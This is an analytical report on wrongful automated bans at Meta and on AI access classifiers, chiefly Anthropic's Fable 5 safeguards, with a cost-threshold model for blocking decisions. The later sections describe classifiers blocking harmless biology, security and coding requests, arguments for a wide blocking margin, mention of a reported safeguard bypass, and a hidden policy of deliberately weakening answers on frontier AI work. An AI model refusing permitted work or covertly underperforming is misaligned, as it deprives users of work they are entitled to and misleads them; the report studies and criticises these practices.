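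Rodney's case is the one involving child safety. According to Constantin, hackers had taken over her accounts. She sent Meta identity documents and complained to the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, but neither helped. If the hackers used her accounts to post abuse material, Meta's software may have flagged the material correctly even though Rodney hadn't posted it. To correct that mistake, a reviewer would have had to check who was controlling the account, not just look more closely at the pictures.

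Meta has reason to be careful about whom it lets back in. In May 2026, hackers used its AI customer-service chatbot to target 34,000 Instagram accounts. An appeal that is very easy for the real owner may also be easy for a thief. This risk is a reason to check identity documents, which Rodney had already sent.

Meta never told Hanson and her husband, who had nearly a million followers, which post was the problem, according to the technology site Notebookcheck. It told Ault even less, saying only that her Facebook account "doesn't follow our rules", according to SmarterArticles' *A Chatbot Is Not an Appeal* (2026), which draws on The Canadian Press and CBC. She stayed up for about 26 hours trying to appeal. When The Canadian Press asked about her, Meta pointed to a blog post about its support tools.

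Austin paid for Meta Verified on both Facebook and Instagram because the subscription promises access to human support. *Metas Willkür unterworfen* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) reports that she spoke to a person only once, and that person could not help her. In the same article, the Berlin journalist Fran Soza Martínez says he followed a link to appeal and found a message that Meta was already checking his documents, although he had not sent any.

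### The Oversight Board's first account case

The Oversight Board, which Meta created to review its moderation decisions, ruled on a permanent account ban for the first time on 4 June 2026, in *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026). The case concerned threats of violence, not child safety. Meta had closed an Instagram account with more than 70,000 followers after the account posted two pictures of a female journalist with a bullseye over her face. The Board agreed that these were credible threats and upheld the ban.

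It was much more critical of how Meta bans people in general. Under Meta's strikes system, most violations add a strike that expires after a year, and an account that collects too many loses features and eventually closes. But a single violation is enough if Meta considers it egregious, and Meta lists posting child sexual exploitation content as an example. Someone whom Meta wrongly accuses of this can therefore lose their account without warning. By contrast, Meta had restricted the account of the man who threatened the journalist ten times before closing it.

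The Board also found that Meta's published rules are scattered over several pages and contradict each other. According to one page, a user may be blocked from posting for 30 days after five strikes, but according to another, it takes ten. On Instagram, Meta does not suspend people temporarily. It only stops them from broadcasting live, which requires more than 1,000 followers, and the next step is a permanent ban.

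More than 750 public comments met the Board's terms for submission. Many came from people who said Meta had banned them over child sexual exploitation content, although they had never posted anything like it. Others said Meta had rejected their appeals within moments. The Board did not investigate these accounts individually and treats them as anecdotal. But it concluded that an appeal is not effective if companies "run the same decision through the same automated process". It wants users to learn which rule they broke and what part automation played, and to be able to explain themselves in writing. It also wants people to review borderline cases, especially when a single violation leads to a ban.

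The Board asks companies to publish the number of accounts they disable under each rule. That would be useful, but its list of requested figures leaves out the number of bans reversed on appeal, which would be better evidence of mistakes.

None of this binds Meta. The case was a pilot, so the Board offered principles instead of formal recommendations, which it expects to make in later account cases. Meta referred this case to the Board. Users who have lost their accounts cannot appeal to the Board, so Lucia and Rodney could not have brought their cases.

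Before the ruling, Meta wrote in its *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* that the review would "bring greater transparency" to such decisions. In July 2026, Poynter's *A hyperlocal news page falls victim to Facebook’s AI* reported that Meta had said it would respond in two months. Three months later, netzpolitik.org asked Meta whether a human oversees every appeal, and how an appeal can work if the same automated system decides it. Ströbele Romero writes that Meta did not answer these questions but did say that it gives users reasons as EU law requires.

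### What EU law promises

The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, gives a banned user three things that the Board could only recommend or that it cannot offer:

- Under Article 17, the platform must give a clear and specific statement of its reasons.
- Under Article 20, it must offer a free internal complaint for at least six months after the decision. Qualified staff must supervise the outcome, and the platform may not rely on automation alone.
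- Under Article 21, the user can take the dispute to a certified outside body.

The outside review usually costs the user little or nothing, and the platform pays the fees if the user wins, as the European Commission's *Out-of-court dispute settlement bodies under the Digital Services Act (DSA)* explains. The platform must engage with the review body in good faith but does not have to obey its decision. The user can still go to court.

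These rights would not have helped most of the people accused of child exploitation in the cases above, because David and Ryan live in Britain, and Lucia and Natalia in the United States. But users inside the EU report similar treatment. Ströbele Romero says Meta often tells them that they broke "a" guideline without naming it, which is hard to reconcile with a duty to be specific.

The Commission preliminarily found in October 2025 that Meta did not let users challenge moderation decisions effectively (European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations* (2025)). One complaint was that people could not attach documents to an appeal, such as proof that a page was theirs. On 30 November 2026, the Commission made a set of Meta's promises legally binding and gave the company four months to carry them out (The Brussels Times' *EU forces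 Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026)). Users who appeal will get a text box and be able to attach up to three files.

This could be a real improvement for someone in Rodney's position, because she had documents and needed somewhere to send them. It would help Lucia less, because she could only guess which picture she had to explain in the text box.

Martha Dimitratou runs Repro Uncensored, an organisation that has documented more than 700 reports of online censorship across Europe this year. She wants Meta to explain who will examine the evidence and how much of that work it will automate. She also wants the Commission to press Meta to set clear deadlines for undoing wrongful bans (Ströbele Romero (2026), in *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach*). The Commission says that accepting Meta's promises does not mean it has found Meta compliant with all the rules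 on reporting content. It currently has no open case on how Meta moderates content or handles complaints.

### How often outside bodies reverse bans

Several high success rates circulate for appeals in the EU, and most of them are not about bans.

| Who decided, and what | Result |
|---|---|
| Platforms' own appeal systems, all moderation decisions since the law took effect | 30% of 165 million reversed |
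| Outside bodies, disputes over Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, first half of 2025 | 52% of closed cases overturned |
| Appeals Centre Europe, all disputes where it saw the content, April 2025 to March 2026 | 59% overturned |
| The same body, October 2025 to September 2026 | 74% overturned |
| The same body, account bans only, where it saw the content, to March 2026 | 35% overturned |

The first two rows come from the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). They show that ordinary appeals have a reasonable chance of success, but they count a deleted comment the same as a lost account. The 59% and 74% include many complaints that a platform had left hateful posts online, so they partly measure too little moderation. Only the last row is specifically about bans.

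Appeals Centre Europe, a certified dispute body based in Dublin, had received more than 14,000 requests to review account bans by March 2026, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026). Over 5,000 were eligible, but it saw the content and reached a decision in fewer than 150. It sided with the platform in about two thirds of those. This gives Meta some support, since it suggests that many people who say they did nothing wrong did break a rule. But the decided cases are under 3% of the eligible ones, and they depended on which content the platforms chose to send. Nobody can tell whether the platforms were right more or less often in the rest.

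Meta supplied the content in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 eligible cases about Facebook and Instagram bans, or about 2%. Platforms sometimes reply that they cannot find the post, or send only the text of the user's profile, which is useless for judging a ban. If nothing suitable arrives within 30 days, the Appeals Centre may decide in the user's favour by default, but users who win this way very often still do not get their accounts back.

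Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report Reveals Extent of Scams on Social Media* (2026), which gives its latest figures, reports some improvement in the information Meta sends about bans, but people challenging a ban on any platform still often get no meaningful result. The Centre also doesn't know how often platforms carry out its decisions.

User Rights, a dispute body in Berlin, does track outcomes. Eder, Russo and colleagues report in *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* that, across all kinds of disputes in 2025, 69% of people who complained to it about TikTok got what they wanted, compared with fewer than 7% of those who complained about Meta. Some of the article's writers work for User Rights, which has an interest in platforms obeying its decisions, and the two companies may attract different kinds of complaint. But neither is likely to explain a tenfold gap. TikTok's results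 also show that a large platform can work with these bodies.

User Rights found the platform's decision unjustified in 84.4% of all concluded cases. That figure makes complainants' cases look stronger than they were, because it includes cases they won when the platform failed to send information. Where User Rights carried out a full legal review, the figure was 72.1%.

The Appeals Centre does not accept disputes about child sexual abuse material or hacked accounts, so it would have turned Rodney away on both grounds. It probably excludes abuse material because its staff would need to see the flagged image to judge the ban, and possessing that image may be a crime if the flag was correct. Some other certified bodies, including ADR Point in Greece, list offences against minors among the areas they cover. But they would also depend on Meta for the evidence, which Meta has rarely handed over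 even for bans that involve no illegal images. It might work better if a child-protection hotline with legal permission to view such material checked the image and told the dispute body only whether it is illegal.

The remaining option is to go to court, because Meta cannot ignore a court's decision. The artist Emma Shapiro began a legal case against Meta in July 2026 over her deleted Instagram account. She and her lawyers say she lost her artistic archive and audience (Dawson (2026), in *Artist starts legal case against Meta for deleting her Instagram account*). Few people will take legal action over an account they use to keep in touch with friends.

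### A banned user in the United States

American law gives a banned user no general right to an explanation, a human review or a decision by an outside body. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 also makes suing difficult, because it protects online services from most lawsuits over what their users post and what the services remove. One part protects services that remove, in good faith, material they consider objectionable, even if the material is legal. Under another part, a service does not count as the publisher of its users' posts, and courts have relied on this to dismiss lawsuits over closed pages and accounts.

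The constitutional right to free speech does not help people whom Meta wrongly bans, because it limits only the government and Meta is a private company. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, rejected a free-speech claim against YouTube for this reason in *Prager University v. Google* (2020).

A claim for breach of contract has better prospects. In *Calise v. Meta* (2024), a case about fraudulent advertisements, the same court held that Section 230 does not necessarily protect a company that breaks its own promises. But the user has to find a promise that Meta broke, and Meta's terms leave the decision to close an account largely to Meta. A user falsely accused of child abuse can claim defamation only if Meta made the accusation to somebody else, and Meta's notice goes only to the account holder. A report to NCMEC does reach other people, but a separate federal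 immunity covers the reports that companies must make.

A serious argument for this immunity is that if every banned user could sue for damages, so could people who really had shared abuse images, and companies might respond by removing less. That argument is weaker against requiring Meta to tell users which rule they were accused of breaking and to have a person read their appeals. This would take some staff time but would not expose Meta to damages for every mistake. An American user can currently appeal to Meta, complain to an agency that does not settle individual disputes, or try to interest a reporter in their case.

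### What press attention changed

Lucia had already appealed when the BBC contacted Meta, and Meta restored her account seven hours later. Meta already had her posts and her appeal, so the BBC's enquiry most likely helped by bringing her case to someone with the authority to reopen the account and giving them a reason to look at it that day.

Wrongly banned users and threatened ones seem to have had the same trouble getting the right person at Meta to look. In the Oversight Board's case, the threatened journalist got Meta to act only because she knew people who worked there. They had to raise her complaints with internal teams twice before the company dealt with the bullseye posts. The Board pointed out that a user without such connections would have had no recourse.

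A reversal after a press enquiry does not prove that the user was innocent. Meta may sometimes restore an account to end an embarrassing story, and journalists pick cases that look convincing. The reversal also doesn't always last. Yassmine Boussihmed, who runs a dress shop in the Netherlands, lost her accounts under a different rule, on account integrity. Meta restored them in the week the BBC asked about them, then suspended her personal one again five minutes later. An influencer in The New York Times' report was banned and reinstated twice. In cases like these, a person at Meta apparently made a decision that its other systems then overrode.

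Meta could find out how many ordinary users would benefit from the same attention. It could pick 100 refused appeals against child-exploitation bans at random and pass them to the staff who handle press enquiries, without telling them that the cases came from a sample. If the staff reversed 20, Meta could estimate that careful review would reverse between 13% and 29% of all such refusals.

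## How do safety classifiers limit access to AI models, and whom do they wrongly stop?

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, and users soon complained that it would not answer harmless questions about biology. Fable 5 could have answered them, but a second AI system was reading the conversations and sending those questions to a weaker model.

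That second system is an access classifier, a trained model that decides whether an AI model may answer a request or whether a user may keep access. Like the classifiers that look for new abuse images, it judges cases by how closely they resemble its training examples. But whether a question about viruses or computer security is dangerous depends mostly on who is asking and why, and the text often reveals neither. Access classifiers therefore routinely handle the kind of difficult case that Google's image reviewers saw only rarely, when a photo's meaning depended on a parent's reasons.

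### From flag to fallback

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, the version released in September, describes a two-stage screening process for cybersecurity. First, a probe screens every conversation by examining the model's activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes text. If the probe indicates that a conversation concerns cybersecurity, a separate language model reads it, and the two results together determine whether the system blocks it. The probe probably comes first because running a second language model on every conversation would be expensive.

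To train the second stage, Anthropic collected harmful exchanges and added variants that imitate attempts to get past the safeguards. It gave extra weight to long tasks that the model carries out by itself, because these allow large-scale abuse. For biology, Anthropic writes rules for what the classifier should allow and block, and produces training examples from them. The classifiers check the model's answers as well as the requests, so they can also block a reply after the model has begun it.

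When a classifier flags something, the company can refuse the request, stop a task partway, limit the account, or send the request to a less capable model (a fallback). Fable 5 mostly uses fallbacks and notifies the user. At launch, Anthropic argued that an answer from Claude Opus 4.8, then its next most capable model, was a far better experience than a refusal.

Independent tests support this. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, a DeepLearning.AI article, reports results from the Agents' Last Exam benchmark. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled itself, and Opus 4.8 passed 17.6% of the tasks that the safeguards diverted to it. The overall pass rate was 22.0%, which implies that the safeguards diverted about 15% of the tasks. The diverted tasks may have been harder or easier than the rest, but a pass rate about five points lower is much better than failing all of them.

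On GPQA Diamond, a published set of graduate-level science questions, the same article reports that Fable 5's score fell from 93.18% to 55.56%, moving it from second place to 94th. The lower score presumably counts each block as a wrong answer, since Opus 4.8 would surely have answered many of the blocked questions correctly. If so, the safeguards blocked about 40% of the questions.

Fallbacks don't always work smoothly either. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that some users' sessions had stopped in the middle of a task. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports a similar problem on OSWorld 2.0, a test of how well a model operates a computer. Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 scored zero on every task where the safeguards intervened.

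### The safety margin

Some of these blocks are deliberate. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company sets its classifiers to block requests it knows are probably harmless, which it calls the safety margin. This margin lies between clearly safe requests, which the classifiers allow, and ambiguous or clearly harmful ones, which they are meant to block. A request to find security flaws in software, for example, is ambiguous because it could help either the software's owner or an attacker.

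Anthropic gives two reasons for the margin. First, classifiers miss some harmful requests, and a stricter setting misses fewer. Second, people try to trick the classifiers, and someone who gets only slightly past the outer edge of a wide margin reaches nothing dangerous. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. Whether that was justified depends on how much harm comes from blocking harmless users and how much comes from missing harmful requests.

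The margin makes it harder to say what counts as a false positive. In the Fable 5.1 system card, Anthropic defines false positives as "uses the classifier is not intended to block". When explaining the margin, it also applies the term to harmless requests that it blocks on purpose. Neither definition covers a virologist doing legitimate research, because Anthropic intends to block virology. Blocking a student's homework question does count as a false positive, although the virologist is just as innocent.

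So a company can reduce its false positives, on the narrow definition, by adding topics to the list of things it means to block, without letting any more people through. The share of harmless requests that the system blocks for any reason is the useful measure for someone who can't get an answer.

### Whom Fable 5 stopped at launch

When Fable 5 launched, its classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means copying a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) states that the company launched the model "with almost all biology queries blocked" and expected many false positives. The alternative was to withhold the model for weeks or months while Anthropic improved the classifier, and the company judged that people who wanted Fable 5 for other work should not have to wait.

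Anthropic was cautious because the model could give someone trying to make biological weapons significant help that they could not find elsewhere. The same knowledge is also useful in medicine. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure that scientists developed from a toxic part of snake venom.

People who worked in computer security also triggered the fallback frequently. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, told CSO that Fable 5 had automatically rerouted his routine incident response and intrusion detection work. A practitioner quoted by SecurityBrief US found that "CVE", the standard label for a publicly known software flaw, often triggered the fallback, even though defenders use the label to look up which flaws they need to fix.

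Some blocks had even less to do with danger. The Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 blocks “Hello” in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits* lists bug reports from users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. One user complained of blocks on benign messages. Another could not get help editing a CV for a job as an application security architect, and a third wanted to use Fable 5 on software for managing laboratories that do no research. The CV case resembles a hash collision in that a person would see at once that nothing was wrong. Bug reports can't show how common such blocks were, because people file them only when something fails.

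### What "less than 5% of sessions" means

Anthropic said at launch that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. The practitioner in SecurityBrief US called this "a roughly 5% false-positive rate", but the figure includes every session with a fallback, even those where the block was correct.

The share of all sessions that a classifier flags may still be close to the share of harmless sessions it flags. Suppose that 1,000 of a million sessions involve someone who wants dangerous help, and that the classifier flags all of them along with 49,000 others. It flags 5% of all sessions and 4.9% of the harmless ones, and 98% of the sessions it flags are harmless.

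An average over all sessions also obscures which users are most affected by errors. Suppose 4% of sessions belong to people who work in biology or security, and the classifier triggers in half of these but in only 1% of the rest. The overall rate is then about 3%, well below Anthropic's figure, so the complaints from security workers are compatible with that figure. Users would learn much more from a separate rate for each profession or subject.

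At least one outside test tried to measure errors by subject. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* put harmless multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a collection of academic exam questions, to Fable 5 and used Opus 4.8 for comparison. The design is good because everyone can agree in advance that the questions are harmless, so every block is an error from the user's point of view. The results hold only for the day of the test, since Anthropic can retune the classifier without changing the model or its name. The test also can't give the error rate for real conversations, because exam questions don't represent what people normally ask.

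### The limits nobody could see

Fable 5 launched with another restriction, which gave users no notice. When the system detected work on cutting-edge AI development, such as building the infrastructure to train large models, it deliberately made Fable 5's answers less effective. Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that Anthropic disclosed this in a paragraph of the model's 319-page system card and estimated that it would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

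Researchers found the paragraph within hours. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology policy, called the practice "secret sabotage". Jeremy Howard of Fast AI, a nonprofit research group, objected that Anthropic was using its best model for frontier research while hindering others who tried to do the same. Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led work on an AI scientist at Anthropic, thought the limits would hold back people who use AI to study cancer and Alzheimer's disease.

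In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert found the biology and security filters frustrating but consistent with Anthropic's principles, because they notify people when they trigger. He considered the hidden limits the damaging part.

Anthropic reversed the policy the day after launch and apologised. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2026), it explained that it had hidden the safeguards because people can probe a visible safeguard to find its limits, so a visible one must be robust, which takes time. A hidden one can be narrower, which Anthropic said had allowed it to launch quickly "with very few false positives". It called this "the wrong tradeoff" and promised that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8. Anthropic recorded the revision in the Fable 5 system card's change log, which confirms that these safeguards are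 now the same kind as the others.

The argument for secrecy is stronger than the critics acknowledged, and Apple had a similar reason for keeping its second hash secret. But Apple planned to hide only how the check worked, not the closure of an account. Anthropic also hid the outcome, so a student whom the system mistook for a rival developer would have received a poor answer and either trusted it or blamed the model for it.

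The secrecy also undermines the claim of very few false positives. Users can't report a block they don't know about, so Anthropic would have had to find its mistakes by checking flagged conversations itself. At 0.03% of traffic, the limits would have affected about 300 requests per million. Making the limits visible may have increased wrong blocks, as Anthropic warned, but it also let users notice them and complain.

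### A stricter classifier in July

On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards for a small group of approved users. Amazon researchers had reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The order barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it switched both off for everyone. Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a new classifier.

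Anthropic reported that the new classifier blocked the technique from Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. It also acknowledged that the classifier flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but gave no figure for the increase.

Anthropic itself said the danger was small, because weaker models that were already available could do the same work, which was routine and defensive. Programmers therefore faced more interruptions to close a gap that, according to the company, had exposed no special abilities. The change probably still made sense, because restoring the model for everyone required it. Governments and companies had no common standard for judging how serious such a bypass was, and Anthropic began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others.

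### What the 85% and 60% measure

On 7 August, Anthropic announced a new biology classifier. The company had rewritten the rules to describe harmless uses in detail, asked internal and outside experts to comment, and retrained the classifier on new examples. In its tests, biology fallbacks fell by about 85% across its products. Questions about symptoms, lab results and schoolwork would now usually get through.

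The 1 September announcement of Fable 5.1 then reported 60% fewer false positives for cybersecurity. The table lists the updates alongside what Anthropic published about harmful requests the classifiers missed.

| Update | Effect on blocks | Harmful requests missed |
|---|---|---|
| July, cybersecurity | More harmless coding requests flagged, no figure | Under 1% for the one reported technique |
| August, biology | About 85% fewer biology fallbacks | No rate in the announcement |
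| September, cybersecurity | About 60% fewer interventions per Claude Code session | Almost none in Anthropic's test set |

Both percentages compare a new classifier with an old one, so neither gives the current error rate. If Fable 5 used to divert 90 of every 100 biology questions, an 85% cut would leave 13 or 14. If it used to divert 40, the cut would leave six.

In August, Anthropic described the 85% as applying to biology fallbacks in general, but in September it described it as applying to harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. The second description fits the new rules better, since requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a weaker model, now Opus 5. The August update probably removed most of the trouble for a pupil revising for an exam, but it may have changed very little for a professional who designs drugs. Anthropic acknowledges that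 Fable 5 was not yet usable for that work.

The 60% reflects a change of rule as well as any gain in accuracy. Anthropic refers to false positives in the summary of its announcement, but in the longer explanation it says that Claude Code users can expect about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session, partly because Fable 5.1 is now allowed to look for vulnerabilities in software. Anthropic had previously meant to block that work, so allowing it would have reduced the number of interventions even if the classifier had become no better at telling harmless requests from harmful ones.

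Suppose safeguards used to intervene ten times a week in a developer's work and now intervene four times. If three of the six interventions that stopped were on requests to find vulnerabilities, the new rule accounts for half the improvement. The comparison is with the previous safeguards on Fable 5. If those included July's stricter classifier, some of the improvement may only have reversed the extra blocks Anthropic had added two months earlier.

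The developer is better off whatever the cause. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to act. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between AI models, said his users wanted to rely less on Claude partly because of the interventions. A blocked developer can take paid work to a competitor, so they can put more pressure on a company than a parent who has lost a free email account.

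### What the classifiers miss

A drop in blocks is good news only if the classifier still catches what it should, since switching it off would also eliminate blocks. Anthropic wrote that it had verified that its new biology classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful research and on dual-use research, which could serve either medicine or weapons. "Generally" could mean 99% or 80%, a large difference in a field where Anthropic considers a single misuse potentially catastrophic. The company may have a good reason not to publish the exact rate, since it could encourage people to keep trying to get past the classifier.

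According to the Fable 5.1 system card, Anthropic ran its cybersecurity classifiers on a set of harmful examples and measured recall, the share they flagged. Recall for Fable 5.1 reached the top of the scale. This rules out a careless loosening of the safeguards, but Anthropic built both the test and the classifier, and real attackers disguise what they want. Anthropic therefore separately tested the safeguards against deliberate attempts to bypass them and found no bypass of critical severity.

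To measure wrongful blocks, Anthropic sampled cybersecurity conversations from two older models, Opus 4.7 and 4.8. An AI grader picked out the purely defensive ones, such as those about fixing known flaws or responding to an attack. Fable 5.1 blocked significantly fewer of these than Fable 5 but more than Opus 5, whose safeguards are less strict.

Using conversations from older models was sensible, because people who use Fable 5 may have stopped asking it questions that it tends to block. The AI grader is the weak point. If it makes the same mistakes as the classifier, it will label some defensive sessions as offensive and leave them out of the harmless group, so the count will miss those wrong blocks. Meta's comparison of AI with human moderators could have the same problem. Anthropic could check its grader by having security professionals grade a few hundred of the sessions without seeing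 the AI's answers.

### How OpenAI handles suspected cyber misuse

OpenAI has also used fallbacks. *Cyber Safety*, a help page for its programming tool Codex, described the system as it stood in May 2026. Classifiers looked for signs of suspicious cyber activity and sent high-risk requests from GPT-5.3-Codex to the less capable GPT-5.2. OpenAI expected this to affect "a very small portion of traffic" but gave no number, and it warned that even work unrelated to security might occasionally trigger the switch. Users could see in their request logs which model had answered, and could report mistakes through a feedback command.

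The restriction could apply to a whole account, and the owner could regain access to the stronger model by joining a programme for verified users. OpenAI planned to switch to checking individual requests instead in most cases, which would be fairer to someone who made one odd request among hundreds of ordinary ones.

But OpenAI still limits the accounts of developers who build on its models through its programming interface (API), under the current rules in its *Cybersecurity checks*. These limits apply to models that OpenAI rates "High" or "Critical" for cybersecurity, including GPT-5.6 Cyber and GPT-6 Cyber. If suspicious activity exceeds certain thresholds, OpenAI may temporarily withdraw access to the model, and further requests return an error. Customers can ask support to restore access before a seven-day period ends. OpenAI may also block individual requests from customers whose data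 it does not retain, sometimes after part of the answer has appeared.

When one person is wrongly flagged, their colleagues can lose access too. If a company gives each of its users a separate identifier, OpenAI may cut off only the flagged user, after human review and warnings. Otherwise, the whole organisation may lose access. A customer-service tool could then stop working because an employee was flagged while testing the company's own defences on the same model.

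A threshold protects most people from occasional errors, as Apple's threshold of 30 matches would have done. It works less well for people whose ordinary work looks suspicious. Suppose two users each send 500 harmless requests a week, and a company limits an account after five flags.

| User | Share of harmless requests wrongly flagged | Expected flags per week | Chance of reaching five flags in a week |
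|---|---|---|---|
| Writer | 0.01% | 0.05 | About 1 in 400 million |
| Security analyst | 1% | 5 | About 56% |

The classifier classifies 99% of the analyst's requests correctly, but the analyst is still more likely than not to lose access in any given week. The calculation depends on errors being independent, which is as doubtful here as it was for near-identical photos. An analyst who spends an afternoon on one problem may be wrongly flagged several times for it, and a company could count those flags as one.

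Under Anthropic's fallback, the analyst would get a weaker answer to each flagged request, but the other 495 would still go to the best model. This penalises innocent users less, but it also hinders guilty users less, because they can keep trying. OpenAI's thresholds are a reasonable response to people who repeatedly probe the safeguards, provided that someone looks at the account before an entire organisation's work stops.

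### Fable 5.2 and the pause

Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026 and kept strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) directs organisations with legitimate work in these fields to Mythos 5.2, the same model with looser safeguards. They can apply for access through two recently expanded verification programmes. These programmes offer the virologist a way to get access that a better public classifier would not, because it would still block virology for as long as Anthropic intends to block it for everyone else.

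Three weeks later, Amodei (2026), who leads Anthropic, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had gone further and paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. He also disclosed a delay in training the next model. Lotz (2026) treated that delay as the main news in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

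In June, Anthropic faced the same choice between waiting for a better classifier and releasing a model with a crude one. It released Fable 5, and much of the burden fell on people with harmless biology questions. Under the pause, everyone outside the approved groups must wait for the next model, whatever their purpose. Fable 5.2 remains available in the meantime, but a biologist whom its classifier wrongly blocks today will benefit from the improved filters only if Anthropic also applies them to that model.

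## How many false positives should an AI access classifier allow?

When Anthropic chose between releasing Fable 5 with a crude classifier and waiting for a better one, it had to weigh the harm of stopping harmless users against the harm of letting dangerous requests through. Every company that runs an access classifier faces the same problem when it decides how suspicious a request must look before the classifier acts. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) derives a simple rule for such decisions in software that sorts cases into two classes.

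Let *p* be the probability that a request is harmful, *h* the harm that acting on it would prevent, and *c* the cost of acting against someone innocent. If the company acts, it makes a mistake with probability 1 − *p*, so the expected cost is (1 − *p*)*c*. If it does nothing, the expected cost is *ph*. Acting is better when *ph* is larger than (1 − *p*)*c*, which is the same as

*p* > *c* ÷ (*c* + *h*).

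If acting on a harmless request is as bad as missing a harmful one, the threshold is a 50% chance that the request is harmful. If missing a harmful request is worse, the threshold is lower, and the company should sometimes act on a request that is probably harmless. Elkan's example is a bank that refuses a large credit card payment that is most likely legitimate.

### One score, three penalties

Suppose a harmful request would do 1,000 units of damage. For an innocent user, a fallback to a weaker model does 1 unit of damage, a ban does 200 and a report to the police does 5,000. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how far apart the thresholds for the three responses are.

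| Action | Cost to an innocent user | Probability of harm needed | Harmless cases worth accepting per harmful one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fallback | 1 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| Ban | 200 | 17% | 5 |
| Police report | 5,000 | 83% | 0.2 |

The last column, *h* ÷ *c*, gives the maximum number of false positives the company may accept for each true positive. It may divert up to 1,000 harmless requests to stop one harmful one, but it may ban at most five innocent people for each guilty one and report at most one innocent person for every five guilty ones. The three actions should therefore have different thresholds. If the company used 0.1% for all of them, it would report many innocent people to the police, and if it used 83%, it would answer most of the dangerous requests.

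The exact percentages depend heavily on the values chosen for *c* and *h*. Only their ratio matters, so changing the harm alone is enough to show this.

| Harm prevented | Fallback | Ban | Police report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 67% | 98% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 17% | 83% |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 2% | 33% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0001% | 0.02% | 0.5% |

In every row, a ban needs stronger evidence than a fallback, and a police report needs stronger evidence than a ban. But a request with a 5% chance of being harmful would justify a ban only in the two lower rows. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation Practices* (2025) points out that people who use such software in healthcare and criminal justice often treat the threshold as fixed and known when it is uncertain. A company can at least check whether a tenfold change in *h* would change its decision. In this example, it would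 reverse the decision to ban but not the decision to use the fallback.

The table also sets the threshold for bans too low, because it assumes that each action prevents the same harm. By the time a company considers a ban, the fallback has already withheld the dangerous answer. If the fallback prevents 950 of the 1,000 units of harm, a ban can prevent at most the other 50, and the threshold for a ban rises from 17% to 80%. A police report may be different, since the police can stop someone who would otherwise move to another model.

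The rule also needs the probability that a request is harmful. A classifier's raw score may be far from that probability, because developers often train classifiers on data in which harmful examples are much more common than in real use. Elkan derives a correction for this difference. Suppose half the training examples were harmful, but only one real request in 10,000 is. A score of 99% then corresponds to a real probability of about 1%, which is high enough for a fallback but far too low for a ban. The correction assumes that real requests resemble the training examples, which is not true when attackers disguise their requests.

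A company can instead try many thresholds on cases whose true answer it knows and pick the one whose errors do the least total harm, a method that *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) describes. This works well for credit card fraud because banks see many cases of it, but nobody has a set of real AI-assisted biological attacks to test on.

### The case for a wide margin

In biology, the worst outcome could be far worse than anything in the table. Even a tiny chance that a missed request would contribute to a deadly epidemic justifies a fallback, which does most users very little harm. Fable 5's safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions at launch. If they stopped only one truly dangerous session in a million, they diverted up to 50,000 harmless ones to do so. That was still worthwhile if the dangerous session would have done more than 50,000 times the harm of a fallback.

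Some legitimate biological research resembles weapons work, which also helps attackers. Producing a live vaccine, for example, requires growing the pathogen it protects against. Anthropic warns that sophisticated attackers know how to make dangerous work look like ordinary research. It cites the 2026 threat assessment by US intelligence agencies, which judge that several states probably maintain offensive biological or chemical weapons programmes. If a researcher and an attacker send requests with the same wording, no threshold can separate them, so the company has to block both or answer both.

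Another reason for caution is that the company may be able to correct a wrongful block later, but nobody can undo the release of a pathogen. A student whom the classifier blocks in June may get an answer in August, after the company has improved it. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had joined Anthropic the month before, called Fable 5's launch safeguards "a little too trigger-happy" in a post that Fortune (2026) reported, and hoped the company could tune them over time.

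This argument can justify blocking anything, even a question about yeast, if the assumed catastrophe is large enough. To avoid this, *h* should count only the harm that a block would prevent. Suppose a catastrophe would do 100 million units of harm. If one in 1,000 malicious users could carry it out with the model's answer, and one in ten of those would fail without it, then *h* falls from 100 million to 10,000, and the fallback threshold is 0.01%. That still allows a very wide margin, but a question about yeast would no longer be blocked.

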